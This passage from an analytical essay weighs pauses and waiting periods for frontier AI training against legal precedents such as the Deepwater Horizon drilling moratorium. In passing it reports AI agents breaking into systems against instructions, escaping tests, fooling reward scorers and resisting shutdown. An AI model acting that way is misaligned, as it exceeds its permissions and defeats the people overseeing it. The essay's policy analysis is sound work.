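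*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the more basic objection that much of history's progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and his colleagues themselves give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have suppressed too much independent action for other reasons. The objection is a good reason not to require general agreement before anyone tries something new, but it has less force against a rule for a few companies whose mistakes could kill strangers.

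### What a public judgement needs

An agency could make the same errors as a firm, so a law should give it ways to find and correct them.

People outside the agency should be able to examine its evidence. In the table, combining the firms' estimates works better than counting their votes, because a vote ignores how strongly each estimate points one way. Outsiders who can see the evidence can also notice faulty tests, as OpenAI later did with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Evidence that would help hackers or rivals has to stay secret, but assessors from outside the agency could examine it in private and publish their conclusions.

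A company's own risk report is a weak basis for a law. thezvi asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement that Meta or xAI couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's SB 53 but treats a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one.

Whoever assesses the risk should have no stake in the finding, because collecting more data won't remove a bias that affects all the data. That rules out the developers and their competitors. It may also rule out an official whose party has promised either to stop AI or to leave it alone, though every assessor will have some opinions. A law can at least forbid assessors to own shares in the industry and make it hard to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

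A developer should also be able to contest the finding. Suppose one assessor wrongly condemns 16% of safe models and wrongly clears 16% of dangerous ones. Requiring a second, independent assessor to agree with the finding would reduce wrongful orders to about 2.5% of safe models. It would also raise the share of dangerous models cleared to 29%, since either assessor could clear one by mistake. Keeping the order in force during a quick appeal would limit the danger, though it would briefly delay safe models.

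A law that rests on an agency's judgement works only if everyone knows what the agency has to prove. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article in Hot Air, Amodei's outline would let the government block a model for "unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process". A company can't contest such a finding until someone defines what is unacceptable.

### How much proof to require

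A *standard of proof* is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. In most American civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because wrongly imprisoning someone is worse than wrongly making them pay a debt. Police can arrest a suspect on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict, partly because an arrest is only the start of the process.

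The same reasoning applies to AI. Let *H* be the damage from a disaster, *p* its probability without a restriction, *r* the share of that probability the restriction would remove, and *C* the restriction's cost, including benefits that reach the public later. The restriction is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost, which means

p > C/(rH).

Suppose a one-month restriction costs $5 billion, a one-year restriction costs $60 billion, and either would halve the chance of the disaster. The table gives the lowest probability of disaster that would justify each.

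| Damage from the disaster | One-month restriction | One-year restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | Never justified |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 12% |
| $50 trillion | 0.02% | 0.24% |

A longer restriction would probably remove more of the risk. But even if the one-year restriction removed all of it, the figures in the last column would only halve. The probability needed should therefore fall as the possible harm grows and rise as the restriction gets longer.

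The last row shows that anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use this formula to stop almost anything, because nobody can tell a 0.02% risk from a 0.002% risk. But a rule that required a catastrophe to be more likely than not before an agency could act would be much worse, because the agency would have to ignore a 40% chance of $1 trillion in damage.

A law could avoid both problems by requiring strong proof of observable facts, while allowing the agency to act even if the catastrophe that might follow is unlikely. For example, the agency might have to show that a model more likely than not can break into well-protected systems without help, and that it has repeatedly done so against instructions. The agency would not have to show that the model will probably cause a disaster.

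The FRONTIER Act already requires more evidence as a restriction continues. The open-ended pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act requires no finding about any model, so by passing it Congress would in effect make a single finding about every system above the compute threshold. That finding should rest on considerably stronger evidence than a 45-day order against one company, because the pause would also stop developers whose models are safe.

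Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one by one is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future (reported in Common Dreams, 2026). If they are right, an agency could never establish that a particular model was safe enough, but it would also struggle to establish that the model was dangerous. Their argument therefore supports a general halt only if there is already good reason to think the overall risk is substantial, or if the law puts the burden of proof on developers.

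### The interests of those who speak

In June 2026, Amodei asked for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf writes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

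His opponents have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so Huang would probably lose sales if they trained less. Meta is trying to catch up with the leading developers, and a freeze would keep it behind them.

Anthropic's interests don't fully explain what Amodei asks for. If the company wanted only to protect its lead, it should prefer a freeze, which he rejects. His rejection is only modest evidence in his favour, because a long freeze would also make it harder to repay investors who bought shares expecting rapid growth.

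A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A firm that benefits from alarm would warn the public 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so its warning raises the probability of danger only to about 11%. A disinterested assessor would give a warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous but only 10% of the time if it were safe, so the assessor's warning would raise the probability to about 47%.

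People are more believable when they say something against their own interests. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing its models' break-ins, and Amodei weakened his own case for founding the company when he admitted that being ahead speeds up the field.

Listeners can check an argument themselves, which they often can't do with testimony. Amodei's argument that competition encourages carelessness would be just as good if Huang had made it, and pointing to Amodei's shares in Anthropic doesn't answer it. His fear that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is closer to testimony. It depends partly on evidence inside his company, so it deserves limited weight until someone without his interests has examined that evidence.

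Charlie Bullock of LawAI has proposed testing Anthropic's motives by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to support or oppose it publicly. According to Common Dreams, he said that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed would have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. His test would show whether Anthropic means what it says, but not how dangerous the models are.

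### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because AI companies hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts.

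Evaluators embedded in an AI company could lose their independence because of pay. Karpf writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator paid a competitive salary by the company's backers will depend on them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud destroyed both firms. He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR is too small to check Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it.

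Hot Air makes the same complaint from the political right, claiming that Anthropic has financial and personal ties to the organisations that would evaluate its rivals. Such ties don't prove that an evaluator's findings are false, and METR's investigators have published unflattering findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a rival has good reason to object if people with these ties can stop its work.

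A captured regulator could be too strict with newcomers or too lenient with everyone. Westover and Sheffield fear leniency, which would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Voluntary self-regulation doesn't avoid this danger, since a company that regulates itself already controls its regulator.

A levy could pay evaluators without letting any company choose or dismiss them. Two hundred evaluators at $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year, about 0.2% of the average of $52 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to computing. The law could also make evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined, though this would make them harder to recruit.

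### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans chose "too fast". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% for "not sure". AP's published results have no "not sure" group, so some of those who answered "about right" may have had no opinion.

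The public held this view before the summer's hacks. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a 2023 poll of 1,001 people in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Regulation also has broad support. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. 65% said too little. The figure was 67% in an October poll of more than 2,500 adults, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*. In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten said it should, including 61% of Republicans.

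But someone can want more regulation because of deepfakes or lost jobs without wanting a limit on training. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, is more useful here. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A law could satisfy both wishes only if the American lead were large enough or China slowed too.

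That result seems at odds with Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), although a temporary pause on advanced systems is much narrower than stopping all AI. Support for such a bill can also depend heavily on how a pollster describes it, especially when few voters have heard of it.

Voters agree more about the pace of AI development than about who should oversee it. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes another poll, in which 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

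These polls justify legislators in considering a slowdown, but they are a poor measure of the danger. In October, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. "High" might mean a 2% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another. The results also don't show how many months of medical progress anyone would give up to reduce that chance.

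### Acting while experts disagree

Elected legislators have a better claim than any company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two scientists who agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to delay it for a year, because one cares more about patients waiting for new treatments. Scientific training doesn't resolve that disagreement. Legislators answer to voters for how they resolve it, and later legislators can reverse their decision.

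Congress doesn't need to decide which experts are right about the probability either. Suppose one group estimates a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, another estimates 0.1%, and legislators think the first group has only a 20% chance of being right. The overall probability is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%.

In the earlier example, this is enough to justify the one-month restriction but not the one-year restriction. Legislators who gave the pessimists only a 10% chance of being right would estimate the risk at 1.09%, which is still just enough to justify the one-month restriction. A legislature can therefore act on a danger that most of its members doubt, as long as the restriction is short and the possible harm is large.

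The weights are also a judgement, and legislators may choose them to please donors or party leaders. As a safeguard, Congress could set the acceptable level of risk while an independent agency estimates the actual level and publishes its reasons, which a court can review. A national vote also doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the government most confident in AI can still let its own developers proceed.

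In American lawmaking, the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree, so any one of them can block a law. If each had the same random errors as a firm in the model, a law worth +1 would fail 40% of the time, while a harmful one worth −1 would pass only 0.4% of the time. This system protects well against a mistaken slowdown but much less well against a mistaken failure to act, because AI development continues unless Congress passes a law.

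## What courts have demanded of industry-wide halts

The eighth premise for a general law is that no narrower lawful measure would be enough. Otherwise, Congress could estimate the danger correctly and still stop more companies than it needs to. Governments have halted whole industries before, often after one company's accident, and companies that had done nothing wrong have sometimes sued. Their lawsuits show what reasons judges expect from a government that halts every company in an industry.

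### One blowout and 33 wells

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells. It stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits, and his department refused to consider new applications. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to most of the companies drilling those wells, sued together with about 40 other firms.

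Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the drilling moratorium on 22 June and gave his reasons in *Order and Reasons* (2010). He found that the government's safety report supported better rules but dealt with BP's accident and did not analyze the danger from the other wells. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, while the moratorium began at 500 feet. The Interior Department had also apparently never considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new requirements.

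The report's summary also claimed that seven experts from outside the government had reviewed its recommendations. But officials added the halt of all deepwater drilling after the review, so five of the experts had never agreed to it.

Environmental lawyers thought Feldman had asked too much. Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that he paid little attention to Congress's express wish that officials suspend drilling when the environment needs protection. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the lawyer David Guest used the judge's aircraft comparison to defend the moratorium, saying that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. Guest was talking about one type of aircraft and Feldman about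 all aircraft, so which comparison fits depends on whether the other rigs shared the part that failed.

#### The second order

Salazar tried to show that they did. On 12 July he replaced the moratorium with a new one and explained it in the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). The blowout preventer, the equipment that should have sealed BP's well, had failed. Only a few companies made blowout preventers, largely from standard parts, and new tests had also found faults in the ones on BP's relief wells.

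He had two further reasons. The first was that BP had been unable to stop the leak for more than 80 days, even with help from other oil companies, and a congressional review had found four of its large competitors no better prepared. The second was that the clean-up had taken most of the available ships and equipment, so if another well had blown out, there might have been nobody to deal with the oil. BP had claimed in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the sea, but by July its skimmers were averaging less than the equivalent of 900. The second reason would have supported a short halt even if every other rig had been sound.

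Salazar also answered the judge's point about suspending rigs one at a time. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they checked after the accident, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its latest inspections. He considered letting rigs restart once they met set criteria but rejected the idea because nobody yet knew what the criteria should be. When the safety test itself is in doubt, checking each company against it gives little protection, and a general halt can be the only way to get time to write a better one.

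The new order restricted drilling by the type of blowout preventer used instead of by depth. According to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), shallow-water drilling and existing oil production could continue. The halt would end on 30 November, allowing time for new safety rules, the sealing of BP's well and the end of the hurricane season. It could end earlier if the three problems were under control.

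Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, thought the new order should survive in court even if Feldman had been right about the first. No court ruled on the question. Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October and gave his reasons in the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Engineers had sealed the well, the department had issued two new safety rules, and the major oil companies had promised $1 billion for equipment to contain future blowouts. Investigators hadn't finished their work, but Salazar judged that the threat had fallen enough to end the moratorium.

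He also set conditions for restarting. Each company had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly, and its chief executive had to certify that it was following the new rules. The department did not approve the first such well until the end of February 2011, so the halt lasted about nine months instead of six for anyone waiting for a permit.

Feldman later found the department in contempt for working around his injunction, but an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Judge Southwick (2013) wrote that the second moratorium had the same scope and substance as the first. Imposing it was still not contempt, because Feldman had blocked the first only because it lacked a proper explanation, and his order didn't forbid the department from trying again with better reasons.

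The Hornbeck litigation is therefore good evidence that an agency must explain why it stops everyone, though it offers little evidence of how convincing the explanation has to be. Feldman doubted the second explanation, noting that nearly everything in it had been available to Salazar before he issued the first order.

### Aircraft, reactors and genes

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore away from a DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Inspectors then found cracks in the engine mountings of other DC-10s. On 6 June the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended the design's certificate, which grounded every DC-10 in the United States but no other type of aircraft. Investigators later traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut at two airlines, where mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting together. Airlines that had never used the shortcut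 still could not fly their DC-10s for five weeks. Grounding them was defensible because in early June nobody knew the cause, and the cracks showed that the danger extended beyond one aircraft.

The FAA kept foreign airlines' DC-10s out of American airspace even after the airlines' own governments had cleared the planes to fly. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), an appeals court ruled that this broke an aviation treaty.

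The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 rested on a closer match between failures. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 had killed 346 people, and satellite data suggested that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways beforehand. Both had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA let the MAX fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and regulators had set new pilot training. Older 737s kept flying because they didn't have the software, and there was no reason to ground Airbus planes.

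An order against one AI model and its copies would be like grounding one aircraft design. To stop every developer by the same reasoning, an official would have to find something that all their models share. The best candidate so far is reinforcement learning with a scorer that the model can fool. But a developer could reply that it trains its models more carefully, just as some airlines could have said that they never used the forklift.

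After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American regulators made reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes to equipment and operator training. Most other reactors kept running, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences for new ones while it worked out what the accident meant for the whole industry. It allowed a new reactor to start low-power tests in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August. Investigators had found problems well beyond one manufacturer, including poor operator training and weak oversight by the commission itself.

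Pausing new licences is legally much easier than shutting down existing operations, because applicants don't yet have permission to operate. AI developers don't need a federal licence to train a model, so any halt would stop them from doing something they are already free to do. If Congress required a licence, an agency could respond to an accident by pausing new approvals while companies kept using the models it had already approved.

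The moratorium on recombinant DNA began in July 1974, before any accident had happened, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't naturally have them, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. They had no evidence that this would happen, but nobody had tested whether it could.

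Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium, although no law required it. It ended after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to match safety precautions to the danger of each experiment. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies but never did.

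Asilomar, often cited as a model for AI, shows that a halt can be short when it covers a few experiments and has a clear task. But the biologists had much less to lose than frontier developers do. Most worked at universities, their results had no large market, and a few months' delay threatened nobody's investment. Their success is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers would hold back voluntarily for long. Because nobody was forced to stop, no court ruled on what a government would have to prove to impose a halt.

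### What an agency must explain

Feldman took his test from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had cancelled a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Under this test, an agency must examine the evidence and rationally explain how it connects to the decision. The judge may not replace the agency's policy with a better one.

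The law therefore requires agencies to satisfy a weak form of the eighth premise. The Commerce Department would have to consider obvious narrower measures, such as suspending only the models that had misbehaved, and explain why they were not enough. It wouldn't have to choose the narrowest measure that might work.

An agency needs legal authority to impose a halt, however well it explains its reasons. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions in much of the country to keep people from moving in with others and spreading the virus. It relied on a 1944 law that let it take measures against disease and listed examples such as fumigation and pest control. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked the ban because Congress had not clearly authorised anything so large. The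 Court applied similar reasoning to the regulation of power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

A Commerce Secretary who used a general trade law to stop all frontier training would probably lose for the same reason. The department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was narrower and used an export law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Lieu called the use of an export law awkward. His AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would each give officials clear authority to act against individual models.

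Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which The News International also describes, only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal court in Washington. In the drilling case, companies were idle for 25 days before Feldman ruled. Anthropic's draft would spare a developer that idle time if the department's case was weak, but a dangerous model could keep running until the judge decided. Quick court review of an order already in force, as suggested earlier, would reduce both problems.

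### What Congress may enact

If Congress had passed the six-month halt on drilling, Hornbeck couldn't have won by pointing to a poor explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act, on which Feldman relied, applies to agencies, not Congress. Courts uphold most economic laws if legislators could have had any rational reason for them. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the reason may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

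Congress could therefore impose a general pause on OpenAI, Meta and Google without proving that their models share a fault or that orders against individual companies would fail. Under American constitutional law, judges usually can't enforce the eighth premise. It is mostly a standard for good legislation that voters can enforce.

Congress has less freedom to act against one company than against a whole industry. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A statute that closed OpenAI to punish it for the Hugging Face attack would raise that problem, while a rule for every developer above a set size would not. Courts have upheld some laws aimed at named companies on the ground that they prevented future harm, including a 2017 ban on federal use of software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But Congress would be safer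 writing a general rule and letting an agency issue orders against particular companies.

#### Paying for a temporary ban

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a severe enough regulation can count as a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the state had permanently forbidden a man to build on two beach lots worth nearly $1 million. The Supreme Court held that the government must normally compensate a landowner when a rule removes all economic value from the land.

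In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners tried to apply this rule to a temporary ban. A regional agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it studied how to keep the water clear. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time, and so deserved payment whatever the agency's reasons. The Court disagreed, six to three, reasoning that planners need time to think and that automatic payment would push them into hasty decisions.

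Judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The Supreme Court has said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it set no fixed limit.

If the government automatically had to pay developers for chips they couldn't use for training, it might owe Anthropic alone up to $26 billion for a six-month pause, half of the company's average yearly commitment to computing. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, however, Anthropic would have a much weaker claim, because it could still sell its existing models and use the same chips to run them for customers. Its claim would grow stronger if the pause lasted for years.

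A permanent ban is harder to assess. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes a proposed new department that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying property usually looks more like a taking than regulating it does. But in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards without paying for the value of the living trees. A government that destroyed a truly dangerous model would have a similar defence.

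### Whether a limit on training restricts speech

Courts require a stronger justification from Congress when a law restricts speech, so a developer would have good reason to argue that training a model is a form of speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. Export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish his code online. He sued, arguing that programmers use code to explain ideas to one another.

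A district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, though other courts have also found that code can be speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted this but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally.

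Bernstein wanted to publish something people could read. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general constitutional right to distribute a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because people don't read them to learn ideas. A limit on training differs even more from Bernstein's case, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing code or research.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a model's answers deserve free-speech protection, largely because people have a right to read them and to use them in their own speech. If they are right, a developer could argue that a ban on training stops protected answers before they exist. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it burdened the press. A developer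 could argue that restricting computing power burdens AI output in the same way.

Even then, a limit on training could survive. When a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content, courts ask whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security and didn't require lawmakers to choose the least restrictive measure.

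A compute threshold is easier to defend in court because it applies regardless of a model's output. A ban on any system able to deceive people is more open to challenge, since officials would have to judge the content of that output. Capability thresholds may track danger better, as Amodei argues, but where possible they should test for actions, such as breaking into a protected network.

### Europe's demand for proportionality

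The European Union's courts can review both laws and agency decisions for proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, go no further than necessary, and not cause harm out of proportion to its benefit. The necessity test is the closest legal equivalent of the eighth premise. In complex scientific matters, however, judges normally overturn a law only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

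*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how the test works when the science is uncertain. Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Legislators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Doctors might then lose related drugs they needed for human patients. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk.

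The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that the EU need not wait for proof, or for patients to suffer, before acting. But the EU may not ban a product because of a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture that scientists have not tested. It must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. Politicians may then decide how much risk is acceptable, and may reject the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

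The evidence against virginiamycin included resistant bacteria in farm animals and experiments suggesting that resistance could spread. The ban covered only feed additives that were antibiotics related to human medicines, and the EU had to review it within about two years.

An EU pause on frontier training would face the same questions. Agents have already broken out of tests and attacked companies, but the risk that a future system disempowers humanity depends more on extrapolation. Under *Pfizer*, the EU wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe, but it would need an expert assessment connecting present evidence to that future risk, and warnings from chief executives would not be enough.

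### A pause and a waiting period

Across these cases, a general halt was easiest to defend when it addressed a cause the affected companies shared, applied to a clearly defined class, and came after officials had considered narrower measures. An end date and a condition for lifting the halt early also helped. The table applies these criteria to the two main proposals for AI.

| | Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's waiting period |
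|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | A tendency to break rules, tested mainly at two developers | Any capable enough model can speed up research on its successor |
| Defined class | Training above 10²⁵ operations, which includes models on the scale of GPT-4 | Models "much more capable" than earlier ones, a term still without a definition |
| Narrower measures | Rules for testing; orders against one model | Approval of each model before developers use it in research |
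| Time limit | None | 60 to 90 days for each model, with extensions possible |
| Condition for lifting | A new department has staff and rules | The wait ends, unless an agency extends it |

The pause has the same kind of problem as Salazar's first order. Feldman objected that a report about drilling beyond 1,000 feet couldn't justify a ban that began at 500. Evidence from the most capable models of 2026 can't easily justify a ban on training another GPT-4. Salazar solved his problem by defining the class of banned drilling according to the equipment that had failed. Congress could similarly pause only the large-scale reinforcement learning of agents that can use tools and networks. Developers could still train models for weather forecasting or biology, unless those models carried the same risk.

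The condition for ending the pause is also weak. Salazar lifted his moratorium when he judged that the danger had fallen, while the AI pause would end when the new department was ready, whether or not the danger had changed. A better law would end the pause after a year unless Congress renewed it, or sooner if independent testers found a reliable way to detect the behaviour that prompted the pause.

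Supporters would also have to explain why narrower measures aren't enough. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute develop ways to track and control agents. Another is in the ban bill itself, under which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. If the department can make individual models safe this way, it is hard to see why every developer must stop until it opens.

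The natural reply is that nobody yet has a test good enough to tell safe models from dangerous ones, as Salazar argued about rigs. That is fair if someone is working on the test and has a deadline for reporting results. Salazar used the argument to justify a halt of four and a half months, and he ordered a report before the halt ended. The argument would be much less convincing for a pause that could last for years.

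The waiting period meets the courts' demands better. It is meant to give researchers more time for safety testing and better security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), so each wait has a purpose as well as an end date. But a developer whose model passed every test in the first 20 days could ask why it had to wait another 40. Amodei's outline also includes independent testing and would let the government block unsafe models, as Common Dreams reported. If that testing works, the wait adds little. Supporters should therefore back the full wait only until regulators have a test they trust, and then let developers who pass it finish early.

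Congress could probably enact either measure, since an American court would ask for a rational reason and, at most, examine the effects on speech and property. The Commerce Department probably couldn't order either one for the whole industry under its present powers. If Congress passed the waiting period and left an agency to define "much more capable", courts would review the agency's definition the same way they reviewed Salazar's first order. Meta could then sue, arguing that its model didn't belong in the class, and the agency would need to answer with evidence about models like Meta's.
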